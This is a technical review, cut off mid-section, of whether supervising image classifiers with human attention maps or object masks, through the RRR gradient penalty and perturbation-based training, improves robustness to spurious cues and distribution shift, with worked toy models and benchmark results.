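# Does training vision models on human attention maps improve out-of-distribution robustness?

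## Human attention maps, model importance maps and distribution shift

Attention supervision trains image classifiers to base their output on the parts of a picture that people look at or mark as important. It is meant to address a kind of failure seen on the Waterbirds dataset, where the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built the dataset in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by combining bird photographs with land or water backgrounds from another collection. According to *Just Train Twice* (2021), 95% of each type of bird in the training images appears on the matching background, and only 56 of the 4,795 images show a waterbird on land. A ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, reached 97.3% accuracy on new images with the same mix, but only 60.0% on its worst combination of bird and background.

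Average accuracy barely reflects the problem. When Sagawa and colleagues stopped training early, average accuracy fell to 93.8%, while accuracy on the worst combination fell to 6.7%. The failure persists in newer work. In *Mind the Tail* (2026), a model trained on a random subset of Waterbirds scored 52.3% on its worst combination.

Several remedies depend on counterexamples, such as images of waterbirds on land. Group DRO, which Sagawa and colleagues tested, needs some in the training set because it minimizes the loss on whichever combination of bird and background is currently worst. In *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026), it reached 82.2% accuracy on the worst combination with such images in the training set and 27.6% without them. A record of where the bird is could supply information that the labels lack. One can use that record to paste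 new backgrounds behind the bird, or to supervise the model's attention, which changes the training objective instead of the images. The question is whether attention supervision makes a model more accurate on out-of-distribution (OOD) data, meaning data drawn differently from its training set, and whether its successes and errors then look more like a person's.

### What people supply

A human attention map shows where people looked in an image, or what they marked as important for a task. The most direct way to make one is with an eye tracker, which uses a camera, usually with infrared light, to record a person's eyes while they sit still in front of a screen. Researchers take the fixations, the moments when the gaze rests on a spot, pool them over several viewers and blur them into a smooth map. *SALICON* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2015) put the price of a laboratory tracker at $30,000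 to $80,000, which helps explain why datasets at the time held hundreds of images and tens of viewers. Most of those datasets used free viewing, in which the viewer has no task, so their maps record what draws the eye, which may not be what identifies the object.

SALICON replaces the eye tracker with a computer mouse. The image is sharp around the pointer and blurrier further out, with half the resolution at 2.5 degrees of visual angle, so viewers have to move the mouse to see detail. Jiang and colleagues treated the faster half of each viewer's mouse samples as jumps between fixations, dropped them, and blurred the rest into a map. Online workers produced maps for 10,000 photographs, with 60 viewers per photograph.

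Mouse data is an imperfect substitute for eye tracking. *Saliency Revisited* (Tavakoli, Ahmed and colleagues, 2017) compared the two on the same 700 images and found that mouse users agreed less with one another than eye-tracked viewers did. Pooled data from 90 mouse users predicted eye fixations less well than data from 15 eye-tracked viewers. Eye-tracked viewers spent relatively more time on faces and text, while mouse users spent relatively more on things one could touch or taste. The two kinds of map disagreed most on background regions, which is a concern for a method meant to steer models away from backgrounds. Part of the gap may come from uncontrolled online collection. Data from *BubbleView* (2017), where viewers click on a blurred image to reveal sharp spots, matched fixations better than SALICON's online data but only as well as SALICON's laboratory data.

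*Learning what and where to attend* (Linsley, Shiebler and colleagues, 2018) introduced ClickMe, a game that collects human attention maps. The player sees an image with its category written above it and paints over the parts most informative for recognizing that category, while a neural network classifies the object from the painted parts alone. A round ends when the network is correct or after seven seconds. The game's 1,235 players produced 472,946 maps of 196,499 images from ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs for object recognition. The maps highlight the faces of animals and the fronts, wheels and cockpits of vehicles.

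Linsley and colleagues then tested whether those regions help people classify images. They flashed partly masked images at 120 participants, who had about half a second to decide whether each showed an animal. Accuracy reached its ceiling when 40% of the ClickMe features were visible, which amounted to only 6% of the image's pixels. When features were ranked by SALICON, accuracy did not reach the ceiling until the whole image was visible. ClickMe therefore seems to be the better signal for classification, and results obtained with free-viewing maps may not hold for task-driven ones.

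Both kinds of map are biased towards the centre of the image, because photographers put their subjects there. In *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022) compared a single average ClickMe map, used for every image, with individual human maps. Only 42 of the 84 networks they tested matched the human maps better than this average map did. A model can therefore gain a good deal of measured agreement by learning to favour the centre.

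Annotators can also outline regions by hand, as when a radiologist circles the part of a scan that supports a diagnosis. An object mask is an outline of the object or lesion, drawn by a person or a segmentation program. A bounding box is less precise because it is a rectangle that also includes some of the background. Masks record where the object is, even though people may not have looked at all of it. For example, a mask gives a bird's tail the same weight as its head, whereas a ClickMe map would not.

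Whether people mark relevant or irrelevant regions also matters. If an annotator marks a hospital's text label on an X-ray as irrelevant, training can discourage the model from using those pixels without constraining how it uses the rest of the image. Training the model to match a graded map of relevant parts constrains it more, because the map also specifies how importance should be distributed within the object. A region that nobody fixated may still be relevant, because people take in a good deal through peripheral vision.

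### What the model supplies

An importance map estimates how much each region of an image affects the model's output. The simplest is the input gradient, which *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) used to visualize image classifiers. If $S_c(x)$ is the model's score for class $c$ on image $x$, the map is the size of the derivative $\partial S_c/\partial x$ at each pixel. A large value means that a tiny change to that pixel would change the score a lot. These maps are fine-grained, but they tend to be noisy, according to the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026).

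Grad-CAM trades detail for clarity. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, worked with the feature maps $A^k$ of a late convolutional layer, each a coarse grid showing where some learned pattern occurs in the image. They averaged the gradient of the class score over each grid to get one weight per pattern, then added up the weighted grids and kept the positive part:

$$\alpha_k^c=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}},\qquad M^c=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

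Here $Z$ is the number of cells in the grid, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. The map was only 14 by 14 cells in the networks tested. But on a photograph of a cat and a dog, the "cat" map covers the cat and the "dog" map covers the dog, while pixel-level gradient images for the two classes look nearly the same.

Vision transformers, the other main family of image models, cut an image into patches and let each patch draw information from the others at every layer. The weights of this mixing are called attention, a technical term that implies nothing about gaze. Attention rollout, from Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, traces the mixing back to the input by multiplying the attention matrices $A^{(\ell)}$ of all $L$ layers:

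$$R=\hat A^{(L)}\cdots\hat A^{(1)},\qquad \hat A^{(\ell)}=\tfrac12 A^{(\ell)}+\tfrac12 I$$

The identity matrix $I$ accounts for the information each patch carries forward from itself. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) points out that rollout tracks the flow of information regardless of which class the model predicts, so unlike Grad-CAM, rollout doesn't give a separate map for each class.

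To see how far such maps can be trusted, Abnar and Zuidema tested theirs on text by deleting words one at a time and measuring the effect on the prediction. On a grammar task, final-layer rollout had a rank correlation of 0.71 with those effects, compared with 0.29 for raw attention. On a sentiment model, where they compared the maps with input gradients instead, the correlations were 0.13 and 0.09. Plausibility is how closely an importance map agrees with the human one. Faithfulness is how accurately it shows what the output depends on, and a map can have either property without the other.

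### The training loss

Attention supervision adds a term to the usual objective:

$$L(\theta)=L_{\text{task}}\big(f_\theta(x),y\big)+\lambda\,D\big(g(f_\theta,x),h\big)$$

The task loss penalizes wrong predictions of the label $y$. The function $g$ computes the importance map of the model $f_\theta$ on image $x$, $h$ is the human map or object mask, $D$ measures the mismatch between the two maps, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of that mismatch. Setting $\lambda=0$ gives ordinary training. The 2017 method "right for the right reasons" (RRR) penalizes input gradients in regions annotated as irrelevant. The neural harmonizer of Fel and colleagues matches input gradients to human maps at several scales. Linsley and colleagues applied the penalty to an attention layer built into the network.

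The choice of $g$ can determine the outcome. In *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost*, Knights (2026) tuned a vision transformer's attention weights on SALICON maps, with rollout as $g$. The transformer's maps became more human-like, and its accuracy stayed essentially the same on both ordinary and shifted images. An equivalent procedure on a ResNet-50, with Grad-CAM as $g$, made the maps less human-like and cut ImageNet accuracy from 80.3% to 68.7%.

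Choosing $\lambda$ by tuning it on examples of the shift that the model will face gives researchers an advantage that few users have. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) therefore selects its models using only in-distribution validation accuracy, which is a stricter test.

### Kinds of distribution shift

A distribution shift is any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is tested on. A spurious cue is a feature, such as the water behind a bird, that predicts the label in training but not under the shift being studied.

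| Shift | What changes | Common tests |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed spurious cue | The cue stops going with the label, or goes with the wrong one | Waterbirds |
| New site or camera | Equipment, staining, lighting, viewpoint | Camelyon17 (tumour tissue from an unseen hospital), iWildCam (wildlife at unseen camera traps) |
| Natural benchmark shift | Unedited images collected in another way | ImageNet-A (photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified), ImageNet-R (art, cartoons, sculpture), ImageNet-Sketch (drawings), ObjectNet (objects in varied scenes) |
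| Corruption | Noise, blur, fog or compression added to existing images | ImageNet-C |
| Adversarial perturbation | Tiny pixel changes computed to cause an error | Attacks with a cap on the size of the change |

*OoD-Bench* (2021) distinguishes two kinds of distribution shift, which do not correspond to these rows. In a correlation shift, the test data contain the same features as the training data, but the features are paired differently with the labels. In a diversity shift, the test data contain features that were absent from training. Waterbirds is close to a pure correlation shift, while data from a hospital with unfamiliar stains are closer to a diversity shift. There is no obvious reason to expect one remedy to work for both.

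The evidence mostly suggests that robustness to one kind of distribution shift does not carry over to another. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions and found that robustness to artificial changes, such as corruptions, transferred little or not at all to naturally collected images. Only training on larger and more varied data helped on several natural shifts, and it did not help every model. Training against adversarial perturbations can even make a model worse when a spurious correlation breaks, an earlier finding that *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026) supports. A gain on Waterbirds, which tests robustness to misleading backgrounds, is therefore rather weak evidence that a model will do better on sketches.

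### Measuring robustness

The usual measure of robustness to spurious cues is worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy across groups of test images sorted by label and cue. Suppose a bird classifier scores 99% and 97% on the two groups with matching backgrounds, and 80% and 60% on the two with mismatched ones. If each matching group makes up 47.5% of the data and each mismatched group 2.5%, the classifier's average accuracy is 96.6% and its worst-group accuracy is 60%.

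For other shifts, researchers often report effective robustness, a term they use for two different quantities. Ponnock (2026), in *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?*, divides OOD accuracy by in-distribution accuracy. Taori and colleagues give an example that suits both definitions, in which model A falls from 80% to 75% under a shift and model B falls from 90% to 76%. The ratios are 0.94 and 0.84, so A keeps a larger share of its accuracy, although B is still slightly more accurate on the shifted data.

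Taori and colleagues themselves use a residual. They fit a curve $\beta$ through ordinary models to predict shifted accuracy from standard accuracy, and ask how far a new model lands above it:

$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_{\text{OOD}}(f)-\beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{ID}}(f)\big)$$

If the curve predicts 68% for a model with 80% standard accuracy and 81% for one with 90%, then A has a residual of +7 points and B of −5. The two definitions agree about A and B, but they can disagree about other models. Two ordinary models lying exactly on this curve both have a residual of zero, but their ratios are 0.85 and 0.90, so the second has a higher ratio only because its standard accuracy is higher. In Ponnock's experiments, longer training raised the ratio and lowered the residual. The safest comparison is between models with equal standard accuracy, because the two measures then rank them identically.

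The residual is useful only if the curve is dependable. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found very regular trends on many shifts, but not on Camelyon17, where models with 95% accuracy at familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50% (chance) to 95% at a new one. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed that noisy labels combined with nuisance features can make the relation between in-distribution and OOD accuracy negative. Training can also improve a model's residual while making it less accurate on shifted data. In tests by Taori and colleagues on one set of video frames, adversarially trained models beat the curve by 6.7 points on average, but the ResNet-50 versions were on average 8.5 points less accurate on the shifted frames than the same network without that training. Studies that use either measure should therefore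 also report raw OOD accuracy.

### What the proposal assumes

For a better match with human maps to produce better OOD accuracy, four things have to hold.

1. The unstable features lie outside the human region. Waterbirds satisfies this by construction. Staining at a new hospital does not, because it colours the tumour along with everything around it. Sometimes the answer depends on the annotator: in a face dataset that Sagawa and colleagues also used, hair colour is the label and gender the spurious cue, so an outline of the hair would exclude much of the cue and an outline of the head would keep it.

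2. The importance map is faithful. An input gradient describes the effect of very small changes. A network can have near-zero gradients across the background and still change its answer when someone replaces the whole background.

3. Changing the map changes what the model uses. Even a map that was faithful before training may stop being so once the loss rewards its appearance, if the weights can satisfy the map term while the old dependence survives. Ponnock's results give some reason for doubt. Vision transformers there copied the attention of another model (not a person's) almost perfectly, and that alone did not bring the other model's robustness with it.

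4. What remains inside the region is stable, and sufficient to predict the label. A classifier confined to the bird can still depend on the colour of its plumage, which a pencil drawing removes.

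## When restricting a model to the regions people use should help, in theory

RRR is the easiest form of attention supervision to analyse because it constrains a model only in the parts of an image that an annotator has marked as irrelevant. A model with two input features is enough to work out when this constraint should raise OOD accuracy, lower it or leave it unchanged.

### The RRR loss

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, attach a mask $A_n$ to each training image $n$. The entry $A_{nd}$ is 1 if pixel $d$ is irrelevant to that image's label and 0 otherwise. If $\hat y_{nk}$ is the probability that the model gives to class $k$, training minimizes

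$$L(\theta)=-\sum_{n,k} y_{nk}\log \hat y_{nk}\;+\;\lambda_1\sum_{n,d}\Big(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_k\log\hat y_{nk}\Big)^2+\;\lambda_2\sum_i\theta_i^2$$

The first term is cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, which falls as the model gives more probability to the correct class. The second takes the input gradient of the summed log probabilities, keeps only the pixels marked irrelevant, and squares the remaining values. The third is weight decay, which discourages large weights $\theta$. Later critics argued that RRR depends on this term.

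Ross and colleagues chose not to reward large gradients on the relevant pixels, because images are often far from the boundary between classes, where those gradients should be small, and because nobody knows in advance how large they should be. The second term therefore doesn't constrain gradients in the permitted region. An all-zeros mask removes the term, while an all-ones mask makes it penalize gradients everywhere, which can improve generalization by itself. A gain from RRR therefore doesn't prove that the content of the masks mattered.

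Validation accuracy is a poor guide for setting $\lambda_1$, because validation images usually contain the same misleading cue as the training images. Ross and colleagues recommend raising $\lambda_1$ until the first two terms of the loss are about the same size, which meant a value of 1,000 in most of their experiments. Being off by a factor of ten made little difference, but a far larger value overwhelms the classification loss, and the model then predicts no better than chance.

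### A model with two features

Suppose the label $y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The core feature is $x_1=y+{}$noise with variance 1, and the cue is $x_2=y+{}$noise with variance 0.25. One can think of $x_1$ as a blurry bird and $x_2$ as a clear view of the water behind it. Least squares, which minimizes the average squared error, favours the cleaner feature:

$$\hat y=\tfrac16x_1+\tfrac46x_2$$

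The classifier answers +1 when this score is positive. For images with $y=+1$, the score averages 5/6 with a standard deviation of $\sqrt5/6$, so the classifier is right with probability $\Phi(\sqrt5)$, or about 98.7%, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the cue reverses, so that $x_2=-y+{}$noise, the average score for these images falls to $1/6-4/6=-1/2$ and accuracy drops to about 9%.

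In a linear model the input gradient for $x_2$ is simply the weight $w_2$, whatever the input. The RRR penalty then amounts to adding $\lambda w_2^2$ to the average squared error, with these results:

| $\lambda$ | Weight on cue ÷ weight on core feature | Accuracy, training conditions | Accuracy, cue reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 98.7% | 9.0% |
| 0.75 | 1 | 96.3% | 50.0% |
| 1.75 | 0.5 | 92.7% | 68.6% |
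| 4.75 | 0.2 | 88.4% | 78.7% |
| Very large | 0 | 84.1% | 84.1% |

A penalty that removes the cue entirely gives about 84% accuracy in both conditions, a gain of 75 points when the cue reverses. But each step down the table lowers accuracy in training conditions, so anyone who chose $\lambda$ by in-distribution validation accuracy would set it to zero. If the cue reverses in fewer than about 16% of test cases and holds in the rest, the model that relies on it is more accurate on average, though its worst-group accuracy is still very low.

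Suppose instead that the cue lies inside the permitted region, like the colour of a bird's plumage. The mask is then zero for both features, so the penalty vanishes and the weights stay at 1/6 and 4/6. Accuracy on reversed cues stays at 9%, however large $\lambda$ is or carefully the annotator drew the outline. A cue spread over the whole picture causes a similar problem. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) added several kinds of cue to small images of clothing. Training on the object alone worked well against a coloured square in the corner, but it gave smaller and less consistent gains against a tint over the full image, because the tint also colours the object.

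### When the penalty removes something useful

The opposite mistake is to mark a reliable feature as irrelevant. If $x_2$ is stable context, it predicts the label at test time just as it did in training, so the penalty lowers accuracy from 98.7% to 84.1% with no benefit. The training data are the same here as when the cue reverses, so the loss function can't distinguish the two cases. Only the annotator can judge which one applies, and an outline of the object doesn't record which surroundings will change.

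Noisy core features cause the damage here. Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, list this as a known reason for lost accuracy, then prove that removing a spurious feature can hurt even without noise. In their smallest example, two core features determine the target exactly, $y=2z_1+2z_2$, and the spurious feature is $s=z_1+\alpha z_2$. The single training example has $z_1=1$ and $z_2=0$, so it gives no information about how $z_2$ affects $y$. Without $s$, the smallest weights that fit the example are 2 on $z_1$ and 0 on $z_2$, so the model ignores $z_2$. With $s$, the model can fit the example using smaller weights, 1 on $z_1$ and 1 on $s$. It then predicts $2z_1+\alpha z_2$, which is closer to the truth than the prediction without $s$ whenever $\alpha$ is between 0 and 4. Outside that range, removing $s$ helps. Whether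 removal helps therefore depends on directions of variation that are absent from the training data.

Khani and Liang also show that removing one spurious feature can make a model more vulnerable to another. This happens in the two-feature model if we add a second spurious cue, $x_3=y+{}$noise with variance 0.5, that the annotator missed. Before any penalty, reversing $x_3$ alone leaves accuracy at 87%, because $x_2$ outweighs it. Once the penalty removes $x_2$, the weight on $x_3$ doubles from 1/4 to 1/2, and the same reversal cuts accuracy to 28%. A mask over the entire background would cover both cues if both were there, but a mask over one known artefact would miss the other cue.

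These calculations assume unlimited training data. With few labelled images, a restriction can help even in training conditions, because it leaves the model fewer ways to go wrong. Pukdee, Sam and colleagues (2023), in *Learning with Explanation Constraints*, give the general result. Let $\mathcal H_\tau$ be the set of models whose importance maps violate the annotations by at most $\tau$ on average. Leaving out small corrections to $\tau$, the error of the trained model $h$ satisfies, with high probability,

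$$\mathrm{err}(h)\;\le\;\min_{h'\in\mathcal H_\tau}\mathrm{err}(h')\;+\;2R_n(\mathcal H_\tau)\;+\;\text{sampling error}$$

Here $R_n$, the Rademacher complexity, measures how well the models in the set could fit random labels on $n$ examples. A tighter constraint lowers $R_n$, so fewer labels are needed, but it can raise the first term by excluding the best models. In the two-feature example, that term rises from 1.3% to 15.9%. More data shrinks the complexity term but not the error added by a bad constraint. The theorem also assumes that test data come from the same distribution as training data, so its guarantee doesn't cover reversed cues.

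### Why a small gradient is not independence

The gradient fully described how the linear model depended on the cue, but it may not do so for a neural network. Take a nearly binary cue, such as a sticker that is present ($x_2=+1$) or absent ($x_2=-1$), and suppose the class score contains the term $\tanh(10x_2)$. This function is steep around zero and almost flat elsewhere. Its slope at +1 and −1 is $10/\cosh^2(10)$, or about $8\times10^{-8}$. With $\lambda_1=1{,}000$, the penalty on the squared slope adds only about $7\times10^{-12}$ per image to the loss. Yet removing the sticker changes the term from about +1 to about −1. RRR misses this change because it measures the slope only at the training images, where $x_2$ is close to +1 or −1, and the function is steep only between those two values.

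Networks of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs, can do this exactly. The function $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2+\tfrac12)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-\tfrac12)$ is 0 at $x_2=-1$ and 1 at $x_2=+1$, and its slope is zero at both points.

Using log probabilities in the RRR loss partly prevents this problem. When a classifier is confident, its probabilities flatten out near 0 and 1 and their gradients become tiny, but taking logarithms undoes this flattening. If the class score were $10x_2$, the log-probability gradient would stay near 10 at both values of the cue. But if the score has already flattened inside the network, as with $\tanh(10x_2)$, the logarithm can't restore the gradient. A noisier cue would be easier to detect, because some training images would have cue values where the tanh is steep.

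Ross and colleagues acknowledged that input gradients can be zero far from the decision boundary, but they presented this as a limit on how well gradients convey salience and still called gradients faithful to the model. *Right for Better Reasons* (2021) objected that input gradients only approximate the decision boundary. It instead constrained influence functions, which trace a prediction back to the training examples that influenced it.

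### The case for perturbing the irrelevant region

Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023), in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, turned the flat-gradient problem into a general argument against relying on gradient penalties alone. They analysed Gaussian process regression, which infers a function from data and has an explicit setting, the length scale, for how slowly the function varies. Their function has two inputs, of which the second is irrelevant, and they supplied the extra information that its slope in $x_2$ is zero at every training point. A shift of $\delta$ in $x_2$ still changes the prediction:

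$$f(x_1,x_2+\delta)-f(x_1,x_2)\;\ge\;\frac{2\delta\alpha}{\beta}\,\Theta\big(x_1^2x_2^6+\delta x_1^2x_2^5\big)$$

Here $\Theta$ gives the order of growth, and $\alpha/\beta$ is the expected value of one over the squared length scale. Shrinking the bound requires making $\alpha/\beta$ small, which means allowing only very smooth functions. A neural network has no separate smoothness setting for the cue's pixels, so the smoothing has to come from weight decay, which also weakens the response to the object. The proof assumes that $\delta$ is small compared with the distance to every training point, so the theorem describes behaviour away from the training data.

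Heo and colleagues derived a similar result for two-layer ReLU networks. Even if every training gradient on the irrelevant features is zero, shifting those features can still change the output in proportion to the size of the shift times the sum of the squared weights. This is because the shift can switch on hidden units that were off at the training image and so contributed nothing to the gradient there.

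Their alternative is to change the irrelevant region during training and require the right answer anyway. With a mask $m$ that is 1 on irrelevant pixels, the loss for one image is

$$\ell\big(f(x),y\big)+\gamma\max_{\|\epsilon\|_\infty\le\kappa}\ell\big(f(x+\epsilon\odot m),y\big)$$

where $\epsilon$ is a change of at most $\kappa$ to each masked pixel. Nobody can compute the maximum exactly for a large network, so Heo and colleagues tried three approximations. One averages the loss over random noise. Another searches for the most damaging change by following gradients, as in training against adversarial perturbations. The last uses interval bounds, which track the full range of values each unit could take and so give a guaranteed upper limit, but it works well only in small networks.

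This loss penalizes $\tanh(10x_2)$ if $\kappa$ is large enough. With $\kappa=2$, the permitted changes include swapping one value of the cue for the other. With $\kappa=0.5$, the function receives almost no penalty, because $\tanh(5)$ is still 0.9999. The perturbations have to be at least as large as the cue's change at test time. Ross and colleagues had earlier raised a related objection, that perturbation methods require someone to decide what counts as a sensible perturbation in each domain.

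Heo and colleagues also prove an upper bound for their method:

$$|f(x_1,x_2+\delta)-f(x_1,x_2)|\;\le\;2C\,\frac{\alpha}{\beta}\,\delta_{\max}f_{\max}$$

The last two factors are the largest shift and the largest function value in the input domain. The important quantity is $C$, the greatest distance, along the irrelevant feature, from any possible input to one that the model already handles with low loss. Thorough perturbation training makes $C$ small without smoothing the whole function. The guarantee is somewhat conditional, since the method works to the extent that training covers the space of perturbations.

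That space is vast when the irrelevant region has many pixels, and Heo and colleagues show that adding random noise there can leave a model relying on that region. Suppose $D$ irrelevant features each equal $y$ exactly, and one relevant feature equals $y$ plus noise of variance $1/K$. A linear model trained with random noise of variance 1 added to each irrelevant feature gives the relevant one a weight of $K/(K+D)$. If $K=1$, that weight is one half with a single irrelevant feature but only 1% with 99. The noise is independent across the irrelevant features, so the model can average it out and recover $y$ from them.

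### How the methods compared

Heo and colleagues tested on four datasets, and none of the masks they used record where people looked. In their version of Decoy-MNIST, each image has a handwritten digit and a coloured panel side by side, in random order. The panel's colour identifies the digit in training but matches a different digit at test. The plant dataset contains photographs of healthy and diseased leaves on a nutrient medium, which standard models use to classify the leaves. In the test images, a constant average colour replaces the background. ISIC contains photographs of skin lesions, and half of the non-cancerous ones have a colourful patch beside them. For Salient ImageNet, they used six classes and about 600 photographs, with masks that software proposed and people approved.

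The first three columns below give worst-group accuracy in percent, averaged over three runs. The last column gives relative core sensitivity (maximum 100), which rises as the model depends more on the object than on irrelevant regions.

| Training | Decoy-MNIST | Plant | ISIC | Salient ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.5 | 54.8 | 55.9 | 47.9 |
| Group DRO | 28.1 | 58.0 | 58.5 | – |
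| RRR gradient penalty | 46.2 | 68.2 | 60.2 | 52.5 |
| Random noise | 19.5 | 64.5 | 55.2 | – |
| Worst-case search | 51.4 | 78.5 | 64.4 | 58.7 |
| Interval bounds | 47.6 | 73.8 | 64.2 | – |
| Worst-case search + RRR | 95.8 | 76.7 | 67.5 | 65.0 |
| Interval bounds + RRR | 95.0 | 80.1 | 65.2 | – |

The gradient penalty beat ordinary training on every dataset, so it can still help despite the theoretical objection. Perturbation training did clearly better than the gradient penalty on the plant images. The gap on ISIC is less certain, because the gradient penalty's score had a standard deviation of 7.4 points across runs. The Decoy-MNIST scores are also inflated for all the methods, because Heo and colleagues chose the settings using validation images with mismatched panels, the same shift they were testing.

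In the test that bears most directly on the theory, Heo and colleagues added noise of increasing strength to the backgrounds of the plant images. With the weakest noise, RRR reached 66.1% worst-group accuracy, almost the same as the 67.2% for worst-case search combined with RRR. With the strongest, RRR fell to 34.8% and the combination to 50.8%. We would expect this pattern if a gradient penalty protects against small changes but fails against large ones.

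On the skin lesion data, worst-group accuracy only partly reflects how much RRR reduced accuracy on cancers. That accuracy fell from 79.6% to 63.2%, while accuracy on non-cancerous lesions without a patch rose from 55.9% to 67.1%. Models trained with perturbations still relied on the patch. When Heo and colleagues painted over it with its average colour, accuracy on images with the patch fell from 99.0% to 62.2% for models trained with worst-case search and from 98.5% to 81.6% for those trained with interval bounds, though results varied widely between runs.

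On Salient ImageNet, the gradient penalty (RRR) improved the relative measure but lowered accuracy. With noise in the irrelevant regions, accuracy was 87.5% for ordinary training and 82.2% for RRR, because RRR had cut accuracy on clean images from 96.4% to 88.3%. Combining RRR with worst-case search gave 93.8% accuracy under the same noise.

The map penalty still performed poorly with other importance maps. On Decoy-MNIST, a penalty on integrated gradients, which add up the gradient along a path from a blank image to the real one, reached only 17.6% worst-group accuracy. In a small vision transformer, supervising the attention maps gave 8.1%, the same as ordinary training, while worst-case search reached 37.4%.

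### Why the two losses may work best together

Heo and colleagues concluded that people should keep the gradient penalty and add perturbations to it. On Decoy-MNIST, each loss alone left worst-group accuracy near 50%, while the two together reached about 95%. Measurements of the trained networks suggest why. The gradient penalty alone reduced the typical gradient on the coloured panel to 0.0023, but it also shrank the gradient on the digit, so the panel's gradient was still 26% as large as the digit's. Perturbation training with interval bounds lowered that ratio to 5% but left the panel's gradient at 6.7. Combining the two losses kept both the ratio and the panel's gradient low. Worst-group accuracy fell to 57.2% with almost no gradient penalty and to 40.1% with almost no perturbation.

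How much the combination adds seems to depend on the size of the cue. Heo and colleagues made the panel half the image because the original Decoy-MNIST, with a small grey square in one corner, was too easy to show differences between the methods. Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, reran the comparison on the original and found average accuracy of 92.2% for RRR and 93.1% for interval bounds with RRR. They argue that both miss higher-order effects, and instead penalize the gradient across a neighbourhood of each image. In the 2023 results, too, the combination did not always help, and on the plant images adding RRR to worst-case search lowered worst-group accuracy slightly, from 78.5% to 76.7%. On ISIC, training with the combination took seven times as long as ordinary training, compared with 2.3 times for RRR alone.

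Newer evidence supports changing the input more than combining losses. In tests by Dembinsky and colleagues, methods that used the object mask to alter the training images raised accuracy under distribution shift by up to 4.8 points on average, compared with at most 1.6 for penalties on the importance map. Combining all four of their losses did not reliably keep the gains of the best single loss, although they had tuned each loss separately and never tuned the combination.

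## Experiments with planted or known misleading cues

It is usually hard to tell which features a classifier has learned from real photographs, so experimenters can plant a misleading cue themselves. They mark the training images with a feature that reveals the label, train one network normally and another with attention supervision, and test both on images where the cue is missing, random or reversed. A third network, trained on images without the cue, shows what accuracy is attainable. If the network trained with attention supervision reaches that accuracy, it probably doesn't rely on the cue.

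Decoy MNIST, which Ross and colleagues built to test RRR, is the simplest case. Each image has a handwritten digit and a 4-by-4 grey square in a randomly chosen corner. In training, the shade of the square depends on the digit ($255-25y$ for digit $y$), but in test images it is random. The ISIC skin lesion photographs contain coloured patches that were not added for the experiments, but researchers know about them and can score images with and without patches separately. Waterbirds is partly artificial, because the birds and landscapes are real but Sagawa and colleagues chose how to pair them. A harsher version, Waterbirds-100, puts every training and validation bird on the matching background, but half of the test birds on the wrong one.

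These experiments can show that attention supervision is effective against a misleading cue that occupies its own region of the image. We can't infer from them how common such cues are when a model moves to a new hospital or camera, because the experimenter chooses the cue's strength and location. The skin patches are evidence that such cues occur in real image collections, but one example gives little idea of how often.

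### The original RRR experiments

Ross and colleagues used small networks with two hidden layers. On ordinary MNIST, their network reached 96% test accuracy. Trained normally on Decoy MNIST, it scored 99.6% on the training images but only 55% on the test images. When they penalized input gradients on the pixels of each square, test accuracy returned to roughly the ordinary MNIST level. But the masks were exact because they came from the program that drew the squares, with no human viewing or annotation involved.

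They also made a toy dataset of 5-by-5 coloured images to see whether the penalty could change which rule a network learns. In one class, the four corner pixels share a colour and the three top-middle pixels all have different colours. In the other class, neither is true. Either rule separates the classes, but the network always learned the corner rule. With a penalty on the corners, it switched to the other rule. The switch required annotations on about 5% of the images, or on only 50 images if every training batch included annotated examples.

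Masks also changed how much data the network needed on the toy images. When everything except the corners was marked irrelevant, the network reached 95% accuracy from fewer than 100 images, compared with almost 10,000 without masks. Marking the corners as irrelevant instead made the network less accurate when data were scarce. Ross and colleagues suggest that the remaining rule is harder to learn, since four pixels can match in only 4 ways but three pixels can differ in 24. So even a mask that correctly excludes a cue can slow learning if it leaves only a feature that is hard to learn.

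The penalty also worked on tabular data. Ross and colleagues added four flower measurements to records of breast tumours so that a network could predict the diagnosis from the flower data alone. When they removed the flower data at test time, an ordinary network's accuracy fell from 92% to 81%, while the accuracy of a network trained with RRR hardly changed.

In one experiment, Ross and colleagues did not need anyone to identify the cue. They trained a network normally, marked the pixels where its input gradients were largest, and trained a new network with a penalty for relying on those pixels. On Decoy MNIST, one round of this restored accuracy to the level of ordinary MNIST, but after more rounds some networks went back to using the squares. The procedure works only if the first network has learned the cue, and a person still has to inspect the resulting networks and choose between them.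 Even so, it makes the Decoy MNIST result rather weak evidence for the value of human annotation.

### Boxes in place of exact masks

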